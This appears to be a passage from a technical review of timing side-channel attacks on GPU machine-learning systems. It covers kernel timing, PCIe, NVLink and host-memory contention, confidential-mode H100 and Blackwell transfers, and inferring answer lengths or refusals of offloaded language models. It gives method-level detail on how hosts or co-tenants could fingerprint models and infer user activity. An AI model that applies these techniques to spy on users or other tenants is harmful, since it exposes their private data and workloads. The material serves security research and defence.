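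Hunt and colleagues believe the leak comes from GPU operations whose duration depends on the data, "probably multiplication by zero". Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, and networks of this kind replace negative results with zero before passing them to the next layer. The image therefore affects how many zeros the next layer receives. If the GPU handles zeros faster than other numbers, that layer's running time depends on the image.

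They tested this idea by repeating the attack on versions of the network with different weights. The attack did little better than guessing when every weight was zero. It was most accurate on a network with random weights, 0.2% of which were zero, and second most accurate on the trained network, which had no zero weights.

The all-zero result fits their explanation because every multiplication then involves a zero, whatever the image. It also fits any other explanation in which the values being computed affect the running time. For example, some values might make the chip draw more power and lower its clock speed, and zero weights would remove that difference too. The experiment shows that the leak depends on what the network computes, because setting the weights to zero stopped the leak while the image size and layers stayed the same.

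The comparison between random and trained weights is weaker evidence. The two networks differ in all their weights and so produce different numbers at every layer, which could matter more than a 0.2% share of zeros. The trained network leaked without any zero weights, so if multiplication by zero is the cause, the zeros must come mainly from the image and the intermediate results. A more direct test would keep the weights the same and change only the number of zeros each layer receives.

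The random network also casts doubt on Hunt and colleagues' intuition for the attack, that a layer's time shows whether the image contains the feature that layer detects. A network with random weights hasn't learned to detect anything useful, yet its times separated the classes better. The timing model may have relied on simpler properties such as brightness or texture, which tend to differ between classes and affect random layers too. In that case the attack would do worse on classes that look alike, such as scans with and without a small tumour.

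The experiments used AMD GPUs running version 1.8 of ROCm, AMD's software for GPU computing, and version 2.9 gave similar results. In preliminary tests, the attack was much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs. This is a serious limitation because the confidential GPUs now in commercial use are NVIDIA's. No one had built or deployed a GPU TEE in 2020, so Hunt and colleagues used ordinary GPUs and assumed protection like that of Graviton, a research design. They took completion times from a function in the GPU's user-level software because this was easier than timing events in the operating system. With a real TEE, a host would probably have to time events from outside that software, perhaps with more noise.

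### Other events that reveal a kernel's duration

A GPU could stop sending an interrupt after every kernel, but Hunt and colleagues identify several other events that would let the host work out when a kernel finished. Programs often make one kernel wait for another, so the launch of the later kernel shows that the earlier one has finished. A copy also waits for all earlier kernels in the same stream (an ordered list of work for the GPU). The copy uses DMA, which the host can detect, so its start shows that those kernels have finished.

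A program could avoid some of these signals by submitting all its kernels at once. Even then, the GPU might finish each kernel before taking the next command from its queue. The host can't read the encrypted commands, but it can see how often the contents of the queue change and estimate the kernel times from that. Telekine's defence, which sends commands of fixed size at a fixed rate, therefore also needs a GPU that empties its queue at a rate that doesn't depend on the work.

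The host can tell kernel launches from copies without decrypting either. The CPU launches a kernel through memory-mapped I/O (MMIO), writing to addresses that the hardware redirects to the GPU. Copies use DMA and usually have different sizes. In a virtual machine protected by AMD's TEE, the hypervisor also controls when interrupts arrive, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes the hypervisor's ability to observe the timing of encrypted operations as a separate side channel.

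Counting these operations gives a rough measure of how much data moves. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) reports 52 MMIO and 4 DMA operations for a GPU program that transferred 1.6 KB, and 9,958 MMIO and 766 DMA operations for one that transferred 6.4 GB. Both counts grew linearly with the amount of data, which works out to about one more DMA operation for every 8.4 MB. On an FPGA, a chip that customers can reconfigure for their own programs, MMIO operations came 10 to 20 microseconds apart on average, and DMA operations about 130 microseconds apart. A host's clock can easily measure gaps that long.

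### Moving objects in encrypted video

Small differences in arithmetic make kernel times depend on the image. A program that decides whether to use the GPU at all can leak information much more plainly. Poddar, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (*Visor*, 2020) found such a leak in cloud services that analyse video from security and traffic cameras.

These services use the CPU as a filter. It decodes each frame, compares it with the background to find moving objects, and crops them out. The GPU then classifies the objects with a neural network, which takes a lot of computation and so runs only when something has moved. If successive frames contain 0, 0, 2 and 3 moving objects, the CPU sends nothing for two frames and then sends 2 and 3 encrypted crops. A host that watches this traffic can infer how quickly the GPU is processing objects, and from that the number and size of the objects in each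 frame. For a camera outside a private clinic, this could show when patients arrive.

Part of this leak comes from the number and size of the transfers. Poddar and colleagues also describe a version in which the CPU sends the whole frame whenever it detects movement. Every transfer then has the same size, and the leak comes from when transfers happen. Each frame is either sent or not, so n frames allow 2ⁿ traces, the same number as for the malicious program that leaks a bit at every step. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so it can leak at most 108,000 bits in that time. Real movement leaks less than this because someone who appears in one frame will usually still be there in the next, which makes the transfers much more predictable.

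Poddar and colleagues infer this leak from the design of the service and don't measure how accurately a host could count the objects. They simulated a different attack, in which they recorded the memory addresses the CPU accessed while it drew boxes around moving objects, and used them to recover the objects' shapes and positions. They generally treat attacks based on timing analysis as out of scope, though their defence sends a fixed number of objects to the GPU at a fixed rate. The leak itself is hard to doubt because the mechanism is simple, but a host would still have to separate the GPU's work for one camera from its other work.

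They also point out that most operations in an image-recognition network, such as multiplying matrices, access the same addresses whatever the image contains. They replace the few exceptions with instructions that don't branch. This protects only the addresses. ResNet50's layers consist largely of such operations, yet in the Telekine experiments their duration on AMD GPUs still depended on the image.

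### Network structure from memory traffic

The design of a network can also be a secret, and it affects timing more than one image does. Suppose memory delivers 100 GB a second and two layers each read 10 MB of weights. A fully connected layer uses each weight once per image, so it may finish in little more than the 0.1 milliseconds it takes to read the weights. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image and might take 2 milliseconds. The amount of data read would not distinguish the two layers, but an observer who also knew their durations could tell them apart, even if the weights were encrypted.

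Wang and Oswald's survey includes an attack of this kind from 2020, DeepSniffer, by Hu, Liang and colleagues. The attacker has physical access to the victim's GPU and uses the way its kernels execute to learn how a network's layers tend to follow one another. The survey reports 75.9% accuracy in recovering the complete architecture. Layer order helps because designers combine layers in familiar ways, so an uncertain guess about one layer becomes more reliable once the attacker has identified its neighbours.

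The 75.9% reflects more than timing. Gu and colleagues describe DeepSniffer as an attack that snoops on the memory and PCIe buses, where an observer also sees how much data moves and, without ORAM, which addresses the GPU uses. For example, an address that the GPU writes and soon reads probably holds the output of one layer and the input of the next, so it marks the boundary between them. ORAM would hide that clue but not the rate of accesses, which changes when the network moves from a layer limited by memory to one limited by arithmetic. It is unclear how accurate DeepSniffer would be with ORAM in place.

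Such an attack matters only if the architecture is secret. Poddar and colleagues treat it as public and protect only the weights, and the design of ResNet50 is already published. The attack would do more harm to a company that serves its own unpublished model.

### Transfers in NVIDIA's confidential mode

Gu and colleagues examined NVIDIA's H100, a commercial GPU with a TEE. They used a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to a protected virtual machine with 64 GB of memory. They identified six kinds of data path between the virtual machine and the GPU, and measured timing on the path to the GPU's management processor, which handles start-up and allocates resources.

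In confidential mode, the driver can't read or write the GPU's protected memory directly, so it sends the management processor a request with the data's size and location. The data passes through the staging buffer encrypted.

Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 transfers in one virtual machine's lifetime, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. For both reads and writes, the 4,096-byte transfers formed a separate, slower group. Most of the time for smaller transfers was overhead from the request itself. They warn that a host could use this timing difference to infer the size of a transfer or what the virtual machine is doing, and recommend making requests take constant time or adding random noise.

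A host can find the queue that holds these requests without help from the virtual machine. A table in shared memory lists the addresses of the queue's parts, and its first entry is the table's own address. The host checks the start of each 4,096-byte page until it finds a value equal to the page's address. A 64 GB virtual machine requires at most about 17 million checks. The host then uses the table to find the queue headers, which are unencrypted.

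Gu and colleagues warn about this channel but did not recover a secret through it. Distinguishing large transfers from small ones reveals at most one bit per transfer. The transfers also carry the driver's own data for managing the GPU, while prompts and model weights take another route. Many of the 4,394 transfers were probably part of the start-up steps that the driver performs for every customer. A host might still learn something from later transfers if the driver makes different requests for different workloads.

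Gu and colleagues also found that the host can see when the GPU clears freed memory. When the virtual machine frees GPU memory, the driver divides it into chunks. A security engine on the GPU overwrites each chunk with zeros, then updates a semaphore, a small value that signals that the step is complete. Neither the semaphore nor the command to overwrite the memory is encrypted, so the host could probably estimate how much memory the program has freed. This could reveal the size of requests if a server allocated and freed memory for each one, but would reveal little if the server reserved all its memory at the start.

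When the driver moves data between host and GPU memory through NVIDIA's unified memory system, the GPU signals that a task is complete by writing an encrypted semaphore to the staging buffer. The host can't read the value, but it should be able to see the ciphertext change and so learn when the task finished. For memory operations at least, this would give the host much the same information as the interrupts in the Telekine attack.

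It is not known whether a host can time the kernels of an ordinary CUDA program in the same way. NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues offer only "reasoned speculation" that its completion signals are either encrypted in the staging buffers or kept inside the GPU's protected memory. An encrypted signal after every kernel would expose the kernel times that Hunt and colleagues used. If the signals stay inside the GPU, the host could get those times only if the program copied data back between kernels or the host could watch the command queue empty.

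As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have recovered an image, a prompt or a model from the timing of CPU-GPU traffic on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU in confidential mode. The closest recent studies measure speed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measures how much throughput and delay an operator should allow for when serving two language models. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) explain which steps take the time on two Blackwell systems. They don't test for leaks, but their results affect how easy it would be to find one.

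On the B300, one of the Blackwell GPUs, confidential mode ran matrix multiplication at 0.998 times its normal speed. Confidential mode therefore probably doesn't hide any dependence of kernel times on data on this GPU, because evening out the times would normally slow the faster cases. It slows traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU much more. Language-model serving lost 13% to 27% of its throughput, and restoring a stored KV cache could take more than twice as long. Yin and Wang attribute this to secure copies, which run one at a time and each take a long time to set up. Copies that don't overlap should be easier for a host to tell apart, and longer delays should be easier to measure.

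The host can observe even more on servers with several H100s. The H100, unlike Blackwell, doesn't encrypt NVLink, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that secure traffic between GPUs therefore has to pass through the host. When a model is split across GPUs, they exchange intermediate results as they work through its layers, and the host can time each exchange.

An attack on a language model might not need kernel times. The GPU sends back a small result for each token, and the host could count these results and time the gaps between them even if everything inside the GPU stayed hidden.

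## Experiments on shared PCIe and NVLink connections

A co-tenant can time its own transfers, which slow down when another customer's data crosses the same connection. Unlike a hostile host, it can't record the GPU's interrupts or watch the staging buffers.

PCIe carries data in packets. The receiving end of a link has a limited buffer, and when the buffer is full the sender holds its next packet until there is room. Several devices often share one connection to the CPU through a PCIe switch. If a GPU fills that connection, packets from a network card behind the same switch have to wait, and whoever is using the network card can measure the wait.

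Encryption doesn't remove the delay caused by contention on a shared link. AES-GCM adds only a short tag for detecting tampering, so an encrypted 16 MB block takes up almost as much of the link as an unencrypted one. ORAM would add traffic and probably make busy periods easier to detect, unless the accesses followed a fixed schedule.

### A network card that times a GPU's traffic

In *Invisible Probe*, Tan, Wan and colleagues (2021) put a GPU and a network card behind one PCIe switch in a server. The victim had sole use of the GPU, an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti. The attacker used remote direct memory access (RDMA) from a separate computer. RDMA lets an authorised machine read part of the server's memory through the network card without involving the server's CPU. Data centres use it for services such as fast shared databases, so a customer may have this access for ordinary reasons.

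The attacker repeatedly reads the same four bytes, waiting for each reply before starting the next read. The attacker's network card records the time of each reply with its own clock. The server's operating system isn't involved in these reads, so its irregular delays don't add noise to the timings. On an idle link, the replies came 1.3 microseconds apart. When a program copied a large array to the GPU and back, the gap grew to 9.6 microseconds.

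The probes could detect even a single keystroke. When someone typed into a remote desktop on the server, the GPU drew each new character, and the resulting small transfer delayed seven probes in a row. Tan and colleagues detected all 480 keystrokes in a typed article, with five false alarms caused by the blinking cursor. The pauses between keystrokes also hint at which letters were typed. In a test with 43 words spelled from only ten letters, the correct word ranked in the top ten of 1,000 candidates two thirds of the time. A user who typed a prompt this way could leak information about it before it reached a model.

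### Telling ten models apart during training

TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, represents a network as a series of operations. The CPU sends data to the GPU for each one, and different operations cause different traffic. Tan and colleagues therefore expected each network to produce its own sequence of delays.

A recording can contain millions of delays, too many for a classifier to use directly. Tan and colleagues divided each recording into windows and counted how many delays in each window fell into each of three size ranges. For example, a window of 1,000 delays might become (20, 900, 80) when the link is mostly idle and (0, 300, 700) when it is busy. A recurrent neural network then processed the sequence of triples in both directions, gave more weight to the most distinctive parts, and selected the most likely model from ten candidates.

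The ten models were a logistic regression, three small networks, two recurrent networks, an autoencoder, an image generator, and two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3. Each trained for 100 rounds on batches of 64 MNIST digits. Tan and colleagues made 1,000 recordings, trained their classifier on 85% of them and tested it on the rest. It identified the model correctly in all of the roughly 150 test recordings, but with a sample that small, the true error rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 2%.

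Most of the ten networks differ greatly in size and structure, which makes them easier to distinguish. The three small networks are harder to distinguish because each adds just one or two layers to the one before, but the classifier separated those too. The experiment included no comparison between closely related large networks, such as ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34.

Tan and colleagues also tried to identify a network's individual layers and failed. They recorded one network with a convolution layer, another with activation and pooling layers, and a third that combined all three. Transfers for different layers overlapped in time, so the third recording was not the first two joined together. The attacker could recognise a network recorded earlier but could not work out the layers of a new one.

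### A disk that times a network card

An ordinary network card may be too slow to congest a link by itself, so Tan and colleagues had the attacker create most of the congestion in their other set-up. The victim browsed the web through a 1 Gb/s network card, and the attacker read from a fast solid-state disk. Both devices connected to the CPU through a hub that could forward 4 GB a second, of which the network card could use at most about 3%. The attacker read the same 4 KB block more than 800,000 times a second, which left so little spare capacity that the victim's packets delayed the disk's replies.

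A similar classifier used these delays to identify, with 93.3% accuracy, which of 100 web pages the victim had opened. Probing the GPU's link from the RDMA card gave 96.3% accuracy on the same task.

Tan and colleagues tried only the disk attack on a commercial cloud. On Alibaba Cloud it reached 91.0% accuracy, although the attacker could make only about 13,000 reads a second. Accuracy fell only slightly with 98% fewer measurements, so very fast probing isn't essential when the event lasts for seconds. But the test did not involve a machine-learning model, and the attacker's program and the victim's browser ran on the same rented machine, so it did not show whether one customer could attack another.

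Tan and colleagues could not find a public cloud that met the conditions for the GPU attacks, which require the attacker to have RDMA access to the victim's server and to know which devices share a switch. The research cloud the team considered used AMD processors, which would add noise because they route PCIe traffic through the same chip as traffic from the processor cores and memory.

*LockedDown* (Side, Yao and Zhang, 2022) argues that a network card and a GPU rarely share a link, because a GPU normally has its own connection to the CPU. This objection is good for desktop computers but weaker for dense servers. Tan and colleagues cite a deep-learning server with eight GPUs, four fast disks and a network card. Its type of CPU has only three full-width connections, so even two CPUs would provide six, too few to give each GPU its own.

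### Several customers on one GPU

Side and colleagues ran the attacker and victim on the same GPU, so they didn't need a shared switch. NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software gives each virtual machine part of the GPU's memory and a turn on its processing units, but all the virtual machines share one PCIe connection.

The attacker repeatedly copies 32 KB to the GPU and times each copy. The data must be in page-locked memory, which the operating system doesn't move, so that the GPU can read it directly through DMA. Otherwise NVIDIA's software makes an extra copy first, which takes a varying amount of time and hides the contention. On a Quadro RTX 6000, a copy took between 8.2 and 9.0 microseconds when the link was otherwise idle. When another virtual machine kept sending blocks larger than 16 KB, every copy took more than 9.0 microseconds.

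Side and colleagues used the channel to send messages between two cooperating programs and to recognise web pages on a personal computer where the attacker had already installed a program. They did not try to identify machine-learning models, but their experiments still show how noise and software changes affect link timing.

Two virtual machines exchanged 64,000 bits a second with an error rate of 0.9%. When three more virtual machines on the same GPU each trained an image-recognition network, the rate fell to 60,000 bits a second and the error rate rose to 3.9%. Other customers' training therefore did little harm to a channel in which the sender deliberately made large copies. An attacker who wants to identify the networks may have difficulty, however, because their training disturbed the link only slightly and the effects of all three would overlap. In a separate test at about 90,000 bits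 a second, heavy traffic from a benchmark that can use up to 80% of PCIe bandwidth raised the error rate from 1.4% to 15.7%.

Changing the victim's software or hardware weakened the attack more than noise did. Side and colleagues recorded visits to 100 popular websites on 12 combinations of GPU, operating system and ordinary browser, and trained a classifier for each combination. When the training and test recordings came from the same combination, accuracy was between 84.4% and 95.2%. The table shows how the best classifier, trained on an RTX 2080 with Windows and Chrome, performed when one part of that setup changed.

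| Source of the test recordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same combination | 95.2% |
| RTX 2060 GPU | 7.0% |
| Firefox browser | 3.7% |
| GTX 1080 GPU | 3.4% |
| Ubuntu operating system | 1.8% |
| Random guessing | 1.0% |

A few combinations were more alike. With Firefox on Ubuntu, a classifier trained on the RTX 2080 was right 52.6% of the time on the RTX 2060. In most cases, though, the attacker would need new recordings from a system that matched the victim's. The same is probably true of machine-learning models, because switching from TensorFlow to another library can change when data moves to the GPU.

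NVIDIA also offers Multi-Instance GPU, a stricter way to share a GPU that gives each customer separate processing units, cache and copying hardware. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Veiled Pathways* that these instances still share PCIe bandwidth as demand changes, and used this to build a covert channel between two instances.

### Timing traffic between GPUs

In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) tested what a program on one GPU could learn about a victim on another GPU that shared its NVLink connection. They used a DGX-1 server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s.

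The attacker repeatedly copies 256 bytes, the most that fits in one NVLink packet, and times each copy. A transfer of only 4 bytes by another program could slow these copies by more than 10%. Zhang and colleagues also read NVIDIA's performance counters, which show how many bytes each link has carried. An operator can restrict access to the counters, but the timing attack works without them.

The victims were eight molecular simulations and ten machine-learning models in training. The models ranged from a simple regression to AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Several GPUs trained each model by splitting every batch between them. The GPUs typically have to exchange weights, or updates to them, for every batch, so a larger network keeps the link busy for longer. At 4 bytes per weight, sending all the weights once over a 20 GB/s link on the P100 would take about 28 milliseconds for VGG16,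 which has about 138 million weights, and about 2 milliseconds for ResNet-18, which has about 12 million.

Zhang and colleagues recorded each program 50 times and used 80% of the recordings for training, which left about ten per program for testing. They summarised each stretch of a recording with 12 statistics, such as its average and range, and gave these to three standard classifiers. The table shows the best classifier's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of recordings labelled as a program that came from it) and recall (the share of a program's recordings that the classifier labelled correctly). Random guessing among 18 programs would score about 6%.

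| GPUs used by the victim | DGX-1, timing only | DGX-1, timing and counters | Google Cloud, timing only | Google Cloud, timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 92.2% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 95.4% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 90.9% | 73.4% | 85.4% |

On Google Cloud, timing became less informative as the victim used more GPUs, perhaps because the attacker monitored only one of the links. The DGX-1 results show no such trend. With only about 180 test recordings, differences of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Taking the best of three classifiers also makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. The weakest classifier scored only 36% on the DGX-1 with two GPUs and timing alone.

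These scores cover all 18 programs, so they don't show how often the classifier confused one neural network with another. Image size may also have helped the classifier separate the five complex networks from the five simple ones, regardless of differences in their layers. Zhang and colleagues trained all ten models on MNIST, whose images are 28 by 28 pixels, but enlarged the images to 224 by 224 for the complex networks, which gave those networks 64 times as many pixels per image.

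Link timing can also reveal the data a program is using. In another test, the victim used the graphics program Blender to draw one of 50 cartoon characters on two V100s. The background, camera angle and resolution stayed the same, so the differences in timing came from the character. Timing alone identified the character with an F1 score of 86.9%. A language model that sends different tokens to different GPUs might leak information about its input in a similar way, but these experiments didn't test one.

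The timing attack requires the two GPUs to be in the same virtual machine or on a server whose users share its links directly. Zhang and colleagues also identified characters from a separate virtual machine, but that attack depended on the performance counters. When the GPUs were divided between two virtual machines, the attacker couldn't create contention with the victim's traffic and so had no timing signal.

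### What a fingerprint reveals about a model

Identifying a model from a list of ten reveals at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and identifying a program from a list of 18 reveals at most 4.2 bits. Any other details about the program come from the attacker's prior knowledge of the candidates. If the victim ran an eleventh model, Tan and colleagues' classifier would still label it as one of the original ten.

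An attacker who knows that a service uses a published network such as ResNet-18 can download a copy and use it to look for altered images that fool the service. A company's unpublished architecture won't be on the attacker's list of known models. Tan and colleagues suggest that an attacker with a large collection of recordings could look for the closest known model, but they didn't test this. For web pages, they found that with one earlier recording of each of 100 new pages, they could recognise 90.8% of them without retraining the classifier. If models behave similarly, an attacker could add new models to the list without retraining, but would still have to run each one at least once.

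None of these experiments recovered weights, and link timing is a poor way to recover them. Two copies of ResNet-18 trained on different photographs have different weights but transfer the same amounts of data in the same order, so their timing recordings should look almost identical.

Conditions in the model experiments also favoured the attacker. In both, the victim repeated the same training steps for 100 rounds, which produces a long, regular signal. A service answering one request transfers much less data, especially if the weights stay on the GPU. The attacker had recordings from the same hardware and software as the victim's, and neither study describes a model test with a third customer's traffic on the link.

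In the Tan, Side and Zhang experiments, the links carried unencrypted data, and all the GPUs predate NVIDIA's confidential mode. Contention should remain when encryption is on, but its pattern would change because secure copies run one at a time, so an attacker would need new recordings. On an H100 server, secure traffic between GPUs passes through the host, so it would congest PCIe instead of NVLink.

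Giving each customer fixed time slots on a link would reduce this leak, but customers can also share other parts of the machine, such as the host memory that Song and colleagues studied and the page migration that *PAGE404* (2026) exploited.

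## Experiments on shared host memory, page migration and paging from disk

When a language model fits in GPU memory, little data crosses PCIe while it generates an answer. Offloading sends weights or working data over PCIe at almost every step, so a host or a co-tenant may be able to follow the model's internal steps by timing that traffic.

What the traffic reveals depends on what the operator offloads. If the GPU fetches the same weights in the same order for every token, an observer can count the tokens but learns little about which tokens they are. Traffic from an offloaded KV cache can also reflect the conversation's length, because the cache grows with the text. According to *PAGE404*, long texts and large batches can quickly make this cache too big for GPU memory.

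Mixture-of-experts models can produce more revealing traffic. In each layer, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If the GPU has too little memory for the whole model, an operator can keep the experts in host memory and have the GPU fetch only those selected for the current token, so the fetches reflect the router's choices.

*In-Depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-Fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading* (Lin, He and Chen, 2025) studied expert offloading in Mixtral 8x7B. The model has 32 layers with eight experts each, and every token uses two experts per layer, or 64 in all. The GPU kept four experts per layer in its own memory and replaced the one that had gone unused longest. In a test on one prompt, about 58% of the experts a token needed were already in GPU memory, so the GPU had to fetch about 27 per token on average.

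Encryption would hide which expert the GPU was fetching, but not how many fetches it made or when. Each of Mixtral's 32 layers can need zero, one or two fetches, so a token could produce up to 3³² patterns, which bounds the leakage at about 51 bits. Identifying one of Mixtral's 32,000 possible tokens takes only 15 bits, so the bound doesn't rule out recovering text this way. Lin and colleagues measured speed and didn't test for leaks. They also tried guessing the next layer's experts, and 84.6% of the guesses were right. Using such guesses to fetch experts early would change the pattern of fetches, but the pattern would still depend on the text.

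### Timing another GPU's writes

In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the attacker can't see any of these transfers and only times reads of its own buffer in host memory. A program on its GPU follows a chain of addresses through the buffer, where each read gives the location of the next. The GPU therefore can't start a read until the previous one returns, so the time for a block of reads shows how long each one took. The program uses a clock available to any GPU program and needs no administrator rights or performance counters.

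The IOMMU of the victim's GPU keeps recent address translations in a small cache. If a translation isn't there, the IOMMU reads several levels of tables in host memory to find it, which is called a page-table walk. A victim that writes to many pages causes more walks than one that keeps writing to the same few. The table reads compete with the attacker's reads at the memory controller.

Song and colleagues tested this explanation on a workstation with two RTX 6000 Ada GPUs. The victim always wrote 4 GB a second, so only the number of pages changed. The attacker's reads took 80 nanoseconds longer when the victim spread this traffic over a large region than over a small one, and the AUC was 1.0 in five runs. The effect grew with the size of the region up to about 24 MiB and then levelled off. The attacker could therefore learn only roughly how the victim used memory. A classifier choosing between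 five region sizes was right 42% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

They then turned address translation off and on again. With translation on, the victim's writes raised the read time by 70 to 79 nanoseconds. With it off, the shift was −0.5 nanoseconds and the AUC was 0.57. When they turned it back on, the shift returned to 70 nanoseconds and the AUC to 1.0. Gradual drift in the measurements could not easily explain this reversal.

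Page-table walks are probably the cause, but the test doesn't prove it. Turning off translation can also change other parts of the route between GPU and memory, and Song and colleagues couldn't observe the walks directly. They also couldn't repeat the test on their other two machines, which they didn't administer. The role of the memory controller is clearer. On a server with two CPU sockets, a victim using the same controller as the attacker raised the read time by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for a victim using the other controller.

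Only the victim's writes to host memory strongly affected the attacker's read time. When the victim's GPU read from host memory, the attacker's read time stayed within 3 nanoseconds of normal, however many pages the victim used. One offloaded language model fetched about 8 GB of weights a second and wrote back about 1 GB of intermediate results and KV data, but the leak apparently came from the writes. This attacker would therefore probably miss the expert fetches that Lin and colleagues describe.

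### From read times to answer lengths

While an offloaded model generates an answer, its writes slightly slow the attacker's reads. The attacker splits the recorded read times into separate answers and measures how long each one lasted. The attacker then converts these durations into token counts, using an earlier run of the same model with known answer lengths.

A model's writes produce a much weaker signal than the artificial traffic in the earlier tests. On the workstation, they added about 6 nanoseconds to a normal read time of 872 nanoseconds, which could itself drift by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute. Song and colleagues therefore took the median read time over each half-second and compared it with the recent past. Over 20 requests, the half-second windows gave an AUC of 0.888 for telling generation from idle time. A detector set up on the first ten requests found nine of the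 last ten. The signal on this machine was too small to estimate token counts.

The two-socket server gave a stronger signal and the rank correlation of 0.99. Song and colleagues set the length of each answer themselves in these tests. The correlations ranged from 0.95 to 0.998 across five models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. With SGLang, a second serving program, the correlation was 0.996.

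When a model could end its own answers, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. Part of the fall may come from the test itself, because about two thirds of the answers reached the 256-token limit and so had the same length, but small random differences in their measured durations would still rank them arbitrarily. This would limit the correlation to about √(1 − (2/3)³), or 0.84, even if the attacker ranked every other answer perfectly.

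Song and colleagues also sorted answers into short, medium and long, and compared the attack with a rough measure of how busy the victim was. The attack did better only on Llama-3.1-8B and tied with the simpler measure on most other models. The researchers claim that the channel carries information about answer length, but not that it works better than simpler signs of activity.

The attack worked from start to finish on six of nine new victim processes. With so few tests, the true success rate under these conditions could be from about 30% to 93%. The attack failed when drift hid the boundaries between answers or made one answer look like several. Answers also had to be at least a couple of seconds apart, because those separated by one second or less merged in the recording. When the model handled two requests at once, the detector found only two periods of activity in a test with 60 requests.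 The attack therefore suits a lightly used private model better than a busy public service.

The attack also needs other traffic to keep the host's memory busy, because the victim's small effect is easier to detect then. On an otherwise idle server, the attack detected nothing until the attacker generated this traffic. It then detected all 30 test windows, but an operator could notice the extra load.

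The victims were also slow. The SGLang model produced about three tokens a second, so a 256-token answer took almost a minute and a half. However, slowness doesn't always help the attacker. The AUC was only 0.53 on a heavily offloaded 7-billion-parameter model that took 1.3 seconds per token, because the model's writes were spread too thinly.

### Refusals

A refusal is often shorter than a full answer, so the attacker can try to recognise refusals by how long they take. This works only if the model refuses briefly and the attacker can separate each answer from the others.

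| Victim model | New processes tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | Balanced accuracy of 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.65 and 0.82; could not separate answers on the third |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | No better than chance on one; could not separate answers on the other two |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | No signal; the model refused only 2 of 22 prompts |

The best result, 0.955, comes from one process of the smallest model. That process handled 44 prompts, half refused and half answered, so the attack made two mistakes. Mistral-7B answered nearly all the forbidden prompts at full length, so the attacker had nothing to detect. Llama's result is harder to explain, because its answers took 90 to 120 seconds longer than its refusals, yet the attack did no better than chance on the one process where it cleanly separated individual requests.

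*CloakLM* (2026), a defence against the theft of model weights, leaves timing attacks on PCIe links, network cards and disks out of scope because they reveal only "coarse properties like model size or architecture". Whether the model refused a request is equally coarse information, but it concerns the user's prompt and could show that someone had asked for help with something the model treated as forbidden.

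### Why a production system did not leak

Song and colleagues tried to detect vLLM, a widely used serving program, running with LMCache, which keeps the KV cache in host memory. They served a 7-billion-parameter model under four conditions. In one, 48 requests were in progress at all times and writes peaked at 8.47 GB a second, a rate at which artificial traffic had leaked strongly. The AUC stayed between 0.495 and 0.497 in all four conditions, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

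Their proposed explanation is that LMCache writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds and then pauses while the GPU computes. They imitated this pattern with artificial traffic. A steady stream of 50 GB a second gave an AUC of 0.85, while bursts at the same speed that filled 16% of the time gave 0.54. But the bursts averaged 8 GB a second, and a steady stream at that rate gave an AUC of only 0.57. It is therefore unclear whether LMCache was hard to detect because it paused or because it wrote too little data.

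In another test with artificial traffic, nothing leaked below an average of about 2 GB a second. This threshold can't apply to every machine, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the workstation leaked while writing less than 1 GB a second. The production system ran on a rented server and the SGLang model that leaked ran on the two-socket server, so a fairer comparison would run both programs on the same hardware.

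### Bounce buffers and confidential GPUs

Copies through a bounce buffer (also called a staging buffer) gave no signal either. Song and colleagues report an AUC of 0.41, probably because a small buffer reuses the same pages for each copy, so the IOMMU needs few new translations.

In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver also copies encrypted data through staging buffers in host memory. This suggests a co-tenant would find it hard to detect a confidential GPU through page-table walks. But Song and colleagues didn't use confidential mode, and the difficulty would depend on the buffers' size and how the driver reuses them. A driver that spread its copies over tens of megabytes might cause as many walks as an ordinary program.

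Memory traffic from the CPU's encryption work could also reveal when an offloaded model is active, if the model moves enough data in confidential mode. Song and colleagues found that a program on the CPU slowed the attacker's reads by up to 210 nanoseconds once the program's data outgrew the CPU's 82.5 MB cache.

The experiment differs from a confidential cloud server in other ways. Song and colleagues showed that the channel works between separate processes, containers and user accounts, but not between virtual machines. Bounce buffers would not protect against a hostile host, which can watch the buffer itself.

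### Delays in moving pages on the GH200

NVIDIA's GH200 combines an Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read host memory directly, and counters in the GPU track how often it reads each region. After 256 reads of a region, the GPU interrupts the CPU. NVIDIA's driver then takes the 64 KB page that the program read last and moves it to GPU memory, where further reads are faster.

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh placed an attacker and a victim in separate containers, each with its own Multi-Instance GPU partition. Both containers use the same driver, which takes longer to move the attacker's page when it is busy with the victim. The attacker measures this delay in three steps.

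1. It reads one of its own pages 256 times, which triggers a request to move the page.
2. It keeps reading and counts how many more reads it can make before the page moves.
3. It starts again with a new page, because the old one is now in GPU memory.

The count is usually 20 to 30 when nothing else is running. It rises when the victim launches work on the GPU or allocates memory, because the driver handles these jobs in a shared queue and may lock information it needs to move a page. The attacker can take up to about 17,000 measurements a second.

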